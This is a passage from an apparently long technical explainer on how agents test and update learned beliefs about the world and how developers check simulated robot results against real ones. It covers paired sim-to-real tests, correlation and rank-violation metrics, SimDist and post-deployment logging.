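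De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect by showing agents the previous action in Pong and several other simulated tasks. With this extra information, the agents performed worse or needed many more demonstrations. In Pong, the agent that saw the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better but earned less reward when it played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving study in a realistic video game. Agents given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than agents without it, but drove about half as far (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though collision counts varied widely.

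Later work describes similar errors. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as a common source of confusion for imitators that use past observations. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to find a cup from the position of a bowl because the two were always together during training. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learned reward functions picked up false causes even when they were trained on people's comparisons of many pairs of examples.

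These results, like those from HackAtari, are only indirect evidence about world models, because the experiments tested policies and reward functions. But if a world model predicted slowing from the brake light instead of the pedal, its predictions would match the driving videos until the bulb failed.

### Testing beliefs deliberately

One remedy is to intervene on the suspected cause. De Haan and colleagues train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, including subsets that leave out the brake light. They then run policies that use different subsets and favour the inputs associated with high returns. With 14 inputs there are 16,384 subsets, but the method estimates each input's contribution separately and needed only tens of episodes in two simple control tasks. It requires inputs that correspond to separate features of the scene, and some of the policies it tries will be bad,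 so crashes that are tolerable in a simulator would make it too dangerous to use on a public road.

Others have looked for less demanding interventions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find misleading inputs, without asking an expert for more advice. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide an imitator towards the relevant parts of the image. This needs no dangerous trials, but somebody has to record the gaze data.

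*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes testing part of ordinary operation for agents with written rules. Each rule states that under condition C, action A produces an observable result Y. When the system encounters a surprise, it proposes possible rules, but a proposed rule cannot guide actions until evidence from several episodes and independent tests supports it. The system decides before each experiment which result would count against the rule. A counterexample then narrows or suspends the rule, and repeated counterexamples can retire it. An action's success does not count as new support for a rule if following that rule caused the success, so the rule cannot generate its own confirmation.

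Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested the system in MiniGrid, a simple grid game, over runs of 40 episodes. A blue key opened a door for the first 20 episodes. After that, without warning, only a green key did. The table shows how often agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the task. The "frozen" agent used the same language model but no learned rules.

| Version of the task | EvoBelief before | EvoBelief after | Frozen before | Frozen after |
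|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only if the door is shut and hands are empty | 61.7% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed action | 78.3% | 81.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Easier control task | 83.3% | 78.3% | 48.3% | 50.0% |

EvoBelief spent many early episodes of the first task on experiments, which lowered its average before the change, so its higher success afterward does not mean that the change helped. The researchers had used the random seeds for the first two tasks during development, but on seeds they had held back, EvoBelief still succeeded in 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the frozen agent. Without active experiments, its success fell to about the level of an agent with no learned rules, because it never gathered enough independent support for the crucial rules.

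The experiments use actions the agent could have used for its task. They worked in a deterministic game, where a key either opens the door or does not, but Wang, Yuan and colleagues say random environments would require statistical tests. They also say costly or irreversible experiments would need risk limits or human approval.

A test is more worthwhile the longer the agent can use the result. Suppose the warehouse robot has a rule that an aisle is blocked. If the aisle is still blocked, trying it means delivering four fewer bins. If it is open, the robot can deliver two more bins per shift. With ten shifts left, the test is worthwhile if the chance that the aisle is open exceeds 1 in 6. With 100 shifts left, a chance of about 2% is enough. A robot that is certain the aisle is blocked would never test it.

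A badly designed test can also create a false belief. One of the island agents concluded that a ring flew farther than other objects because its shape was more aerodynamic. The simulation had no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared throws made under different conditions.

### Expiry dates and alarms

Developers can schedule tests by giving each rule an expiry date, after which the agent has to check the rule before relying on it again. Suppose the blocked aisle has a 1% chance of clearing before each shift, and the other figures stay the same. If the robot checks every fifth shift, it will lose an average of about 82 bins to failed checks and missed opportunities before it finds the aisle open. If it checks every 20th shift, it will lose about 38, and if it checks every 100th, about 118. Developers who do not know how often the rules change cannot calculate the best interval. An expiry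 date also does not protect an agent from a rule that fails the day after a check.

Another option is gradual expiry, in which old evidence loses weight. If each new trial reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, an agent with a long record of successes will lower its estimate below one half after seven failures instead of about 200. But a single accidental failure will lower the estimate by about ten percentage points, and the agent will also forget rare events that still matter.

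An *alarm* responds to prediction errors instead of elapsed time. Suppose an agent uses each of 200 rules once a day, and every rule fails by accident 1% of the time. An alarm that sounds after any failure will produce about two false alarms a day. Requiring two failures in a row for the same rule reduces this to about one false alarm every 50 days, but the agent must then act on a false rule at least twice before the alarm sounds.

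The choice is harder when the old rule already fails often. On the warehouse floor, a change raises the chance of a slip from 10% to 30%. An alarm that waits for several slips in a row gives these averages.

| Slips in a row needed | Moves between false alarms on the old floor | Moves before an alarm on the new floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 14 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 51 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 175 |

An alarm based on every slip and every clean move would use the evidence more efficiently, but developers would still have to balance false alarms against delayed detection. Neither kind of alarm can detect changes in the effects of actions the agent avoids.

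An alarm also works only if the agent compares its predictions with what happened. At each step, Wang, Leong and colleagues have language models write out what they had predicted, compare this with the observation and rewrite their summary of the situation. This raised success rates in all their reported comparisons, by 0.7 to 31.6 percentage points, but required the models to generate more text at every step. The tests did not include unannounced changes in the rules.

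False alarms do less harm if an alarm triggers a test instead of deleting the rule. EvoBelief keeps the evidence for a suspended rule, so new support can restore it. The warehouse robot would keep its rule for the normal floor while the polish lasts, and test the rule again when the robot stops slipping.

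## Checking simulated results against the real world

A policy can pass every test in a simulator and still fail in a real warehouse, because the simulated floor may not behave like the real one. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and its performance in the physical setting. Developers can measure it with a *paired test*, running the same policies on the same tasks in both settings and comparing the results. The simulator can be a hand-written program or a learned world model, such as a video generator conditioned on actions.

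### Running a paired test

Suppose the developers of the warehouse robot have five candidate policies and want to know whether they can use their simulator to choose among them. They set up 20 starting situations on the real floor and recreate each in the simulator. They then run every policy from every start in both places, with the same time limit and definition of success. In the simulator, the policy chooses each action from simulated images, so one wrong image can lead to actions that the real robot would not take.

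A hand-written simulator can check success directly, but a video model only produces pictures, so a person or another model has to judge whether the task succeeded. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) used GPT-4o as the judge in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, after testing it on videos with known outcomes, where it rarely counted a failure as a success. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 in a similar test and shows it three frames from each rollout, so it could miss a collision that happens between frames. If people judge the real runs and a language model judges the simulated ones, a difference in how strictly they judge will also look like a sim-to-real gap. Developers can check for this by having the language model judge videos of the real runs too.

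Developers should compare the policies' rankings, success rates and failures in simulation with those in the real world. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best policy, but an accurate success rate is needed to judge whether that policy is good enough. Comparing failures shows whether the simulated results match the real ones for the right reasons.

Suppose a policy succeeds from 14 of the 20 starts in the simulator and from 14 on the real floor. It succeeds in both from ten starts, only in the simulator from four, only on the real floor from another four, and in neither from two. The outcomes match for 12 starts, or 60%. Two unrelated sets of results with 70% success would match 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). The simulator therefore gets the success rate exactly right but predicts which starts will fail on the real floor barely better than chance. Real runs from the same start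 can also differ, so the developers should repeat some of them to see how much agreement is possible.

Real trials are slow, so most comparisons are small. Ten successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from 30% to 70%. Developers would need nearly 400 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one. Automation makes it easier to run more trials. *World-Gymnast* (2026) tests policies on AutoEval, a platform with two robot arms where a separate policy resets the scene after each trial.

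### What a correlation can hide

Most studies summarise a paired test with Pearson's correlation. If policy i has a real success rate of x_i and a simulated one of y_i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √( Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)² )

The correlation is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even if the simulated rates are far from the real ones, as with these five policies.

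| Policy | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Simulated success | 50% | 58% | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| Overstated by (points) | 30 | 23 | 16 | 9 | 2 |

The simulator identifies E as the best policy. But if the warehouse requires a success rate of at least 50%, all five policies qualify in the simulator and only three qualify on the real floor. The simulator overstates the weakest policy's success rate by 30 percentage points.

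Here the developers could correct the simulated rates, because real success equals 1.875 times simulated success minus 73.75. The correction magnifies errors, so an error of four points in a simulated rate becomes 7.5 points in the corrected one. It is also valid only if new policies and conditions fit the same equation.

A high correlation does not guarantee that the simulator ranks policies correctly either. Suppose three good policies succeed 70%, 75% and 80% of the time in the real world, but 80%, 75% and 70% of the time in the simulator. A fourth policy succeeds 10% of the time in both. The simulator has reversed the order of the three good policies, but the correlation across all four is still 0.97 because the fourth does so much worse than the others in both places.

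*Spearman's* correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of success rates. Another measure, *mean maximum rank violation*, also takes account of how much a wrong order matters. For each pair of policies, the violation v_ij is the difference between their real success rates if the simulator reverses their order, and zero otherwise. The measure takes the worst violation for each policy and averages over the n policies:

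MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j v_ij

In the example with four policies, the worst violations are 10, 5, 10 and 0 points, so the average is 6.25. For policies A to E, the average is zero because the simulator ranks them correctly, even though its results differ from the real ones by 16 points on average and by as much as 30. A report therefore also needs to include a measure of these gaps, such as the average and the maximum.

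### Comparisons with real robots

The first studies to compare simulated and real results used hand-built simulators. SIMPLER (2024) recreated real robot scenes in simulation and found a strong correlation between simulated and real success. It also checked whether policies reacted to new lighting and backgrounds in simulation as they did in reality. More recent studies replace the hand-built scene with a learned video model.

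Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) came closest to the design above in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. For each task, they recorded about 600 episodes of a two-armed robot playing with the objects, which took one person around six hours, and trained video models on the recordings. They tested four kinds of policy, including versions saved partway through training, on pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile into a tray. They ran each policy from the same 20 starting conditions in the model and on the robot.

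*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model that needs only one real image to start from. The paper states that simulated and real success rates "highly correlate", and a summary of it on the website Papernotes gives the correlation as 0.78. The real rates for the main set of tasks came from an earlier study by other researchers, not from new trials paired with the simulated ones.

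In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared world models instead of policies. They used each model to generate training data for a policy and to predict futures for a planner, in two hand-written simulators (RoboTwin and LIBERO) and on a real two-armed robot. The tasks differed between platforms, so the comparison between simulated and real results is looser than in a paired test.

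The fourth comparison comes from a vendor's report on its own model. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) tested a video model that their employer, Runway, offers to robotics companies. They ran 1,450 rollouts in the model, had people rate the robot's progress, and compared the ratings with existing results from a real-robot benchmark called RoboArena.

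| Study | What it compared | Real results | Correlation | Change in friction or load? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4 kinds of policy, 4 tasks | 20 starts per policy and task | 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the task | None reported |
| Quevedo and colleagues | 3 policies, 17 tasks | From an earlier study | 0.78 | None reported |
| Jin and colleagues | 6 world models, 2 real tasks | 10 trials per model, use and task | 0.35 and 0.52 (Spearman) | None reported |
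| Chen and colleagues | 8 policies | From RoboArena | 0.95 | None reported |

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence here that a learned model can rank policies, because they tested policies both in the model and on the robot from matching starting conditions. In three of the four tasks, policies tended to score slightly higher in the model than on the robot. The starting conditions came from the same range of situations as the model's training data, which makes agreement easier. Including half-trained policies may also have raised the correlations, since they are usually easy to tell from finished ones.

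Jin and colleagues found much weaker agreement. With only six models, neither of their correlations with the real robot can be distinguished from chance. TesserAct was the best planner in LIBERO, with 38% success, but on the real robot it never poured water and wiped the table in only three of ten trials. CogVideoX succeeded only 2% of the time in LIBERO but wiped the table in five of ten trials. Even this reversal could be luck, since five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between 24% and 76%, and three with a rate between 11% and 60%. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model, use and real task, no trial succeeded. The study is therefore better evidence that these systems struggle on a real robot than that simulators rank them wrongly.

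Runway's model correctly identified the best and worst of the eight policies but misordered some of the six in between. Chen and colleagues report a mean maximum rank violation of 0.033 and describe the worst error between any two policies as negligible. But an average over eight policies can hide a larger error. If only one pair were reversed, a value of 0.033 would mean that those two policies' real scores differed by about 13 points out of 100. Chen and colleagues also say they tested how well the model ranks policies, not how well it predicts absolute success rates, so their result does not show whether any policy is good enough to use.

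### When the policy is unlike the training data

Quevedo, Liang and Yang's earlier study shows how a learned model can misjudge a policy's level of success. They compared their video model with the LIBERO simulator, which stood in for the real world. Part of the model's training data came from a robot policy called OpenVLA, which they tested with and without random noise added to its actions. The first row of the table shows their results averaged over four groups of tasks.

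| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| OpenVLA with a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with more noise | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with the most noise | 0% | 12% |

The model underestimated the familiar policy's success rate and greatly overestimated those of the clumsy ones. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that it tends to simulate successes that would not really happen when the actions are unlike those it was trained on. They also note that it ranked the three noisy policies correctly. If the first row is included, however, the model ranks a noisy policy that succeeds 9% of the time above the familiar one, which succeeds 67% of the time. The noisy policy's simulated score was uncertain by about 15 points, so another run might rank these two correctly, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the 41-point error in the score.

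This is a form of model exploitation that needs no search, because the noise alone takes the robot into situations where the model predicts overly good outcomes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* concludes that, in general, agreement between simulated and real results depends on which policies are tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states. Developers should therefore include some policies they expect to fail, and repeat the paired test when they adopt a new kind of policy.

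*GigaWorld-1* (2026) examined seven world models on eight tasks, with more than 324,000 rollouts, and found that their reliability in evaluating policies depended on factors including their training data, action representation and memory. Agreement between one model's simulated results and real results is therefore weak evidence that another model's results will agree.

### Agreement under one set of conditions

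None of the four recent comparisons reports changing friction or load between episodes. Quevedo and colleagues' project page lists trials in which they put a computer next to a carrot, replaced the carrot with a radish or gave unfamiliar instructions. SIMPLER varied lighting and backgrounds, which are also changes in appearance. Such tests show whether a policy recognises the carrot, but not whether a simulator predicts what happens when the carrot is heavier or the table more slippery.

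A simulator that matches the real world under one set of conditions may not match it under another. Suppose the warehouse developers trained their simulator on recordings from the normal floor, then compared two policies before and after somebody polished the floor. The table shows how many of 100 bins each policy delivers.

| Policy | Normal floor, simulated | Normal floor, real | Polished floor, simulated | Polished floor, real |
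|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 93 | 91 | 92 | 40 |
| Careful | 86 | 84 | 85 | 80 |

On the normal floor, the simulator ranks the policies correctly and is off by only two bins. On the polished floor, it still ranks the fast policy first, although that policy now delivers half as many bins as the careful one. A comparison limited to the normal floor would not have revealed this error. It is more useful to compare the predicted and real effects of polishing the floor. The simulator predicts that the fast policy will deliver one fewer bin after polishing, but the policy actually delivers 51 fewer.

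Video models that start from a single image are especially likely to make this mistake. An image does not show how heavy a box is or how slippery the floor is, so the model has to rely on values typical of its training recordings. A model that also receives recent frames and actions could in principle infer the friction from an earlier slide, as the context encoders in Lee and colleagues' experiments did. Developers can test whether a model does this by starting the simulated run shortly after a real slip.

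Some changes are easy to make on hardware. The developers can put weights in half of the bins, mix loaded and empty bins in random order, and give the policy no information about which are loaded. They can dim the lights or replace the boxes. To change friction, they can cover part of the floor with a slippery sheet. They should compare simulated and real results separately for each condition, because an average over all conditions could hide that the simulator overestimates performance on one surface and underestimates it on another.

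### Training over randomised dynamics

Developers can respond to a known gap between simulation and the real world by training the policy in a simulator whose physics varies. At the start of each episode, the simulator sets properties such as friction, load and motor strength at random, without giving the policy their values. A developer who does not know the real friction can choose a range that probably includes it.

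What the policy learns from this depends on its memory. If it receives information only about the current situation, it has to find one way of driving that works tolerably on every floor. The warehouse robot might brake early everywhere and deliver 85 bins on each floor, six fewer than is possible on the normal one. A policy that also receives recent movements can learn to brake early only after they show that the floor is slippery, and could come close to 91 bins on the normal floor and 85 on the polished one.

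The range is a guess. If it is too narrow, the real floor may lie outside it, and if it is too wide, a policy without memory becomes needlessly cautious. Randomising a number also covers only the changes that number describes, so it would not prepare a robot for the stiff door. Developers still need a paired test to check whether the range was wide enough, preferably with some real conditions near its edges.

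### Correcting the dynamics with real data

Another response is to keep most of what the agent learned in simulation and correct only what is wrong. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues assume that the errors are mainly in the dynamics. In their example, a robot inserts a peg in a hole. Moving the peg closer to the hole and aligning it better brings the robot closer to success in both simulation and reality, but the movement required may differ.

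Their method, SimDist, begins with an expert policy trained in a physics simulator. They record this expert, earlier and weaker versions of it, and episodes in which they disturb its actions, so that the data include mistakes and recoveries. From these recordings they train an encoder that turns observations into a code z, a dynamics model that predicts later codes, a reward model and a value model. The planner scores each candidate sequence of T actions by

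R = Σ_{k=0}^{T−1} γ^k r̂_{t+k} + γ^T v̂_{t+T}

where r̂ is the predicted reward and v̂ is the predicted value of the state in which the sequence ends.

On the real robot, everything except the dynamics model stays frozen. The robot acts, and training reduces the squared distance between each code the model predicted and the code the encoder computes from what happened. This is ordinary supervised learning from recorded movements, including failed attempts, so it needs no real rewards.

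Levy and colleagues tested SimDist on four real-world tasks. A robot arm inserted a peg and screwed in a table leg, and a four-legged robot crossed soft foam and, with slippery material wrapped around its feet, climbed a Teflon-covered slope. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data per task, SimDist improved steadily and typically scored about twice as high as any other method. On a recorded climb held out of training, updating the model cut its average prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019. The updated model predicted a front-foot slip that it had previously missed, and the planner chose different movements.

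RLPD and IQL, which continued to train by reinforcement learning on the real robot, made little progress or lost what they had learned in simulation. SGFT, which transfers a value function from simulation, avoided this collapse on the arm tasks but learned much more slowly than SimDist. SimDist also overtook Diffusion Policy and π0.5, which imitated 100 human demonstrations. The comparison on the arm tasks is somewhat uneven, because RLPD and IQL received a reward only for success, whereas SimDist had a detailed reward model from simulation. On the walking tasks, all methods used the same reward model, and SimDist still did best.

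Two further experiments suggest why the method works. When Levy and colleagues let the encoder change during real training, peg insertion failed completely, because the codes no longer matched those the frozen reward and value models had been trained on. In simulation, SimDist inserted the peg in 90% of trials after training on the full mixture of recordings, but in only 10% after training on the same amount of data from the expert alone. Like the informed operator's recordings, the expert's contained too few mistakes to learn from.

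The assumption that only the dynamics are wrong has limits, because the value model also learned from simulated physics. The arm's planner looks one second ahead and the walking robot's half a second, and everything later depends on the value model. If a warehouse robot needed two seconds to stop on a polished floor, a frozen value model might still give a high score to a speed at which the robot could no longer stop in time. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen models can limit performance when they no longer distinguish good real trajectories from better ones.

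SimDist also adapted to one surface at a time. The Teflon stayed in place while the robot collected data, and none of the tasks returned the robot to ordinary ground. Half an hour of practice each morning might be acceptable for a floor that changes overnight and then stays the same, but it would be far too slow if the surface changed with every delivery.

### Driving and other rare failures

All of these comparisons use benchmark tasks in which successes and failures are both frequent. Driving is harder to check because the failures that matter most are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a car has a serious crash no more than once in ten million miles, testers would have to drive it about 30 million miles without a serious crash. If the software then changed, those miles could be poor evidence about the new version.

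Developers are building learned simulators for this purpose. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that policy evaluation is among the stated uses of the driving model GAIA-3. OmniDreams generates only what the car's sensors would receive, while a conventional simulator called AlpaSim handles traffic and physics. This division makes a paired test easier to interpret because developers can check the images and the physics separately. A simulator's results still have to be compared with those from the road to establish whether it is suitable for evaluation.

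The comparison has to rely on events more common than crashes, such as hard braking, drifting out of a lane or a safety driver taking over. A developer can replay the start of a recorded drive in the simulator and check whether the same software brakes hard in the same places. If hard braking happens once in 100 miles, 10,000 miles contain about 100 cases to compare. Good agreement on hard braking makes the simulator more credible, but a crash may involve conditions that ordinary braking doesn't test, such as a skid or a broken sensor. Developers can stage some of these conditions on a test track by wetting the surface or covering a camera, then run the same scene in the simulator.

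### What to log after deployment

A paired test covers the policy, simulator and conditions of the day it took place. Developers can keep extending it after deployment if they log enough to recreate each episode. For the warehouse robot, they would record the starting situation, the software version, the load, the robot's observations and actions, its model's predictions and what happened. Notes about cleaning, repairs and new equipment help explain later changes. The log should also include near misses and every human intervention. A delivery does not count as a success if a worker had to catch a falling bin. Jin and colleagues recommend keeping human supervision and an emergency stop in physical deployments, and reporting all interventions.

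Each week, the developers can run the simulator from a random sample of logged starting states and compare the simulated outcomes with the logged ones. If they also use the logs to retrain the simulator, they need to hold back some episodes for this comparison. The logs cover only what the current policy does, so the developers also need some real-world trials of actions it avoids.

A fall in performance becomes easier to detect as the robot makes more deliveries. Suppose the paired test led the developers to expect 85% success, and the robot achieves 80%. Chance alone would often cause a five-point shortfall over 50 deliveries, but almost never over 1,000. After a serious accident, the developers should run a new test without waiting for statistical evidence of a decline.

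| Sign | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Success falls clearly below the rate the paired test led developers to expect | The current policy from recent starts, in both places |
| Prediction errors rise, even though deliveries still succeed | The affected movements, such as braking or turning |
| The robot fails in a way that never occurred in the simulator | The same failure, staged safely on the real floor |
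| Loads, surfaces or lighting leave the range of the original test | Several values in the new range |
| Developers change the policy, the simulator or the robot's hardware | The full paired test, including the old conditions |

Prediction errors may rise before the success rate falls, and the alarms described earlier can detect that rise. For example, a robot with worn tyres might still deliver every bin while taking slightly longer to stop each day. The developers would then have time to test it on a closed floor before it hits a shelf.
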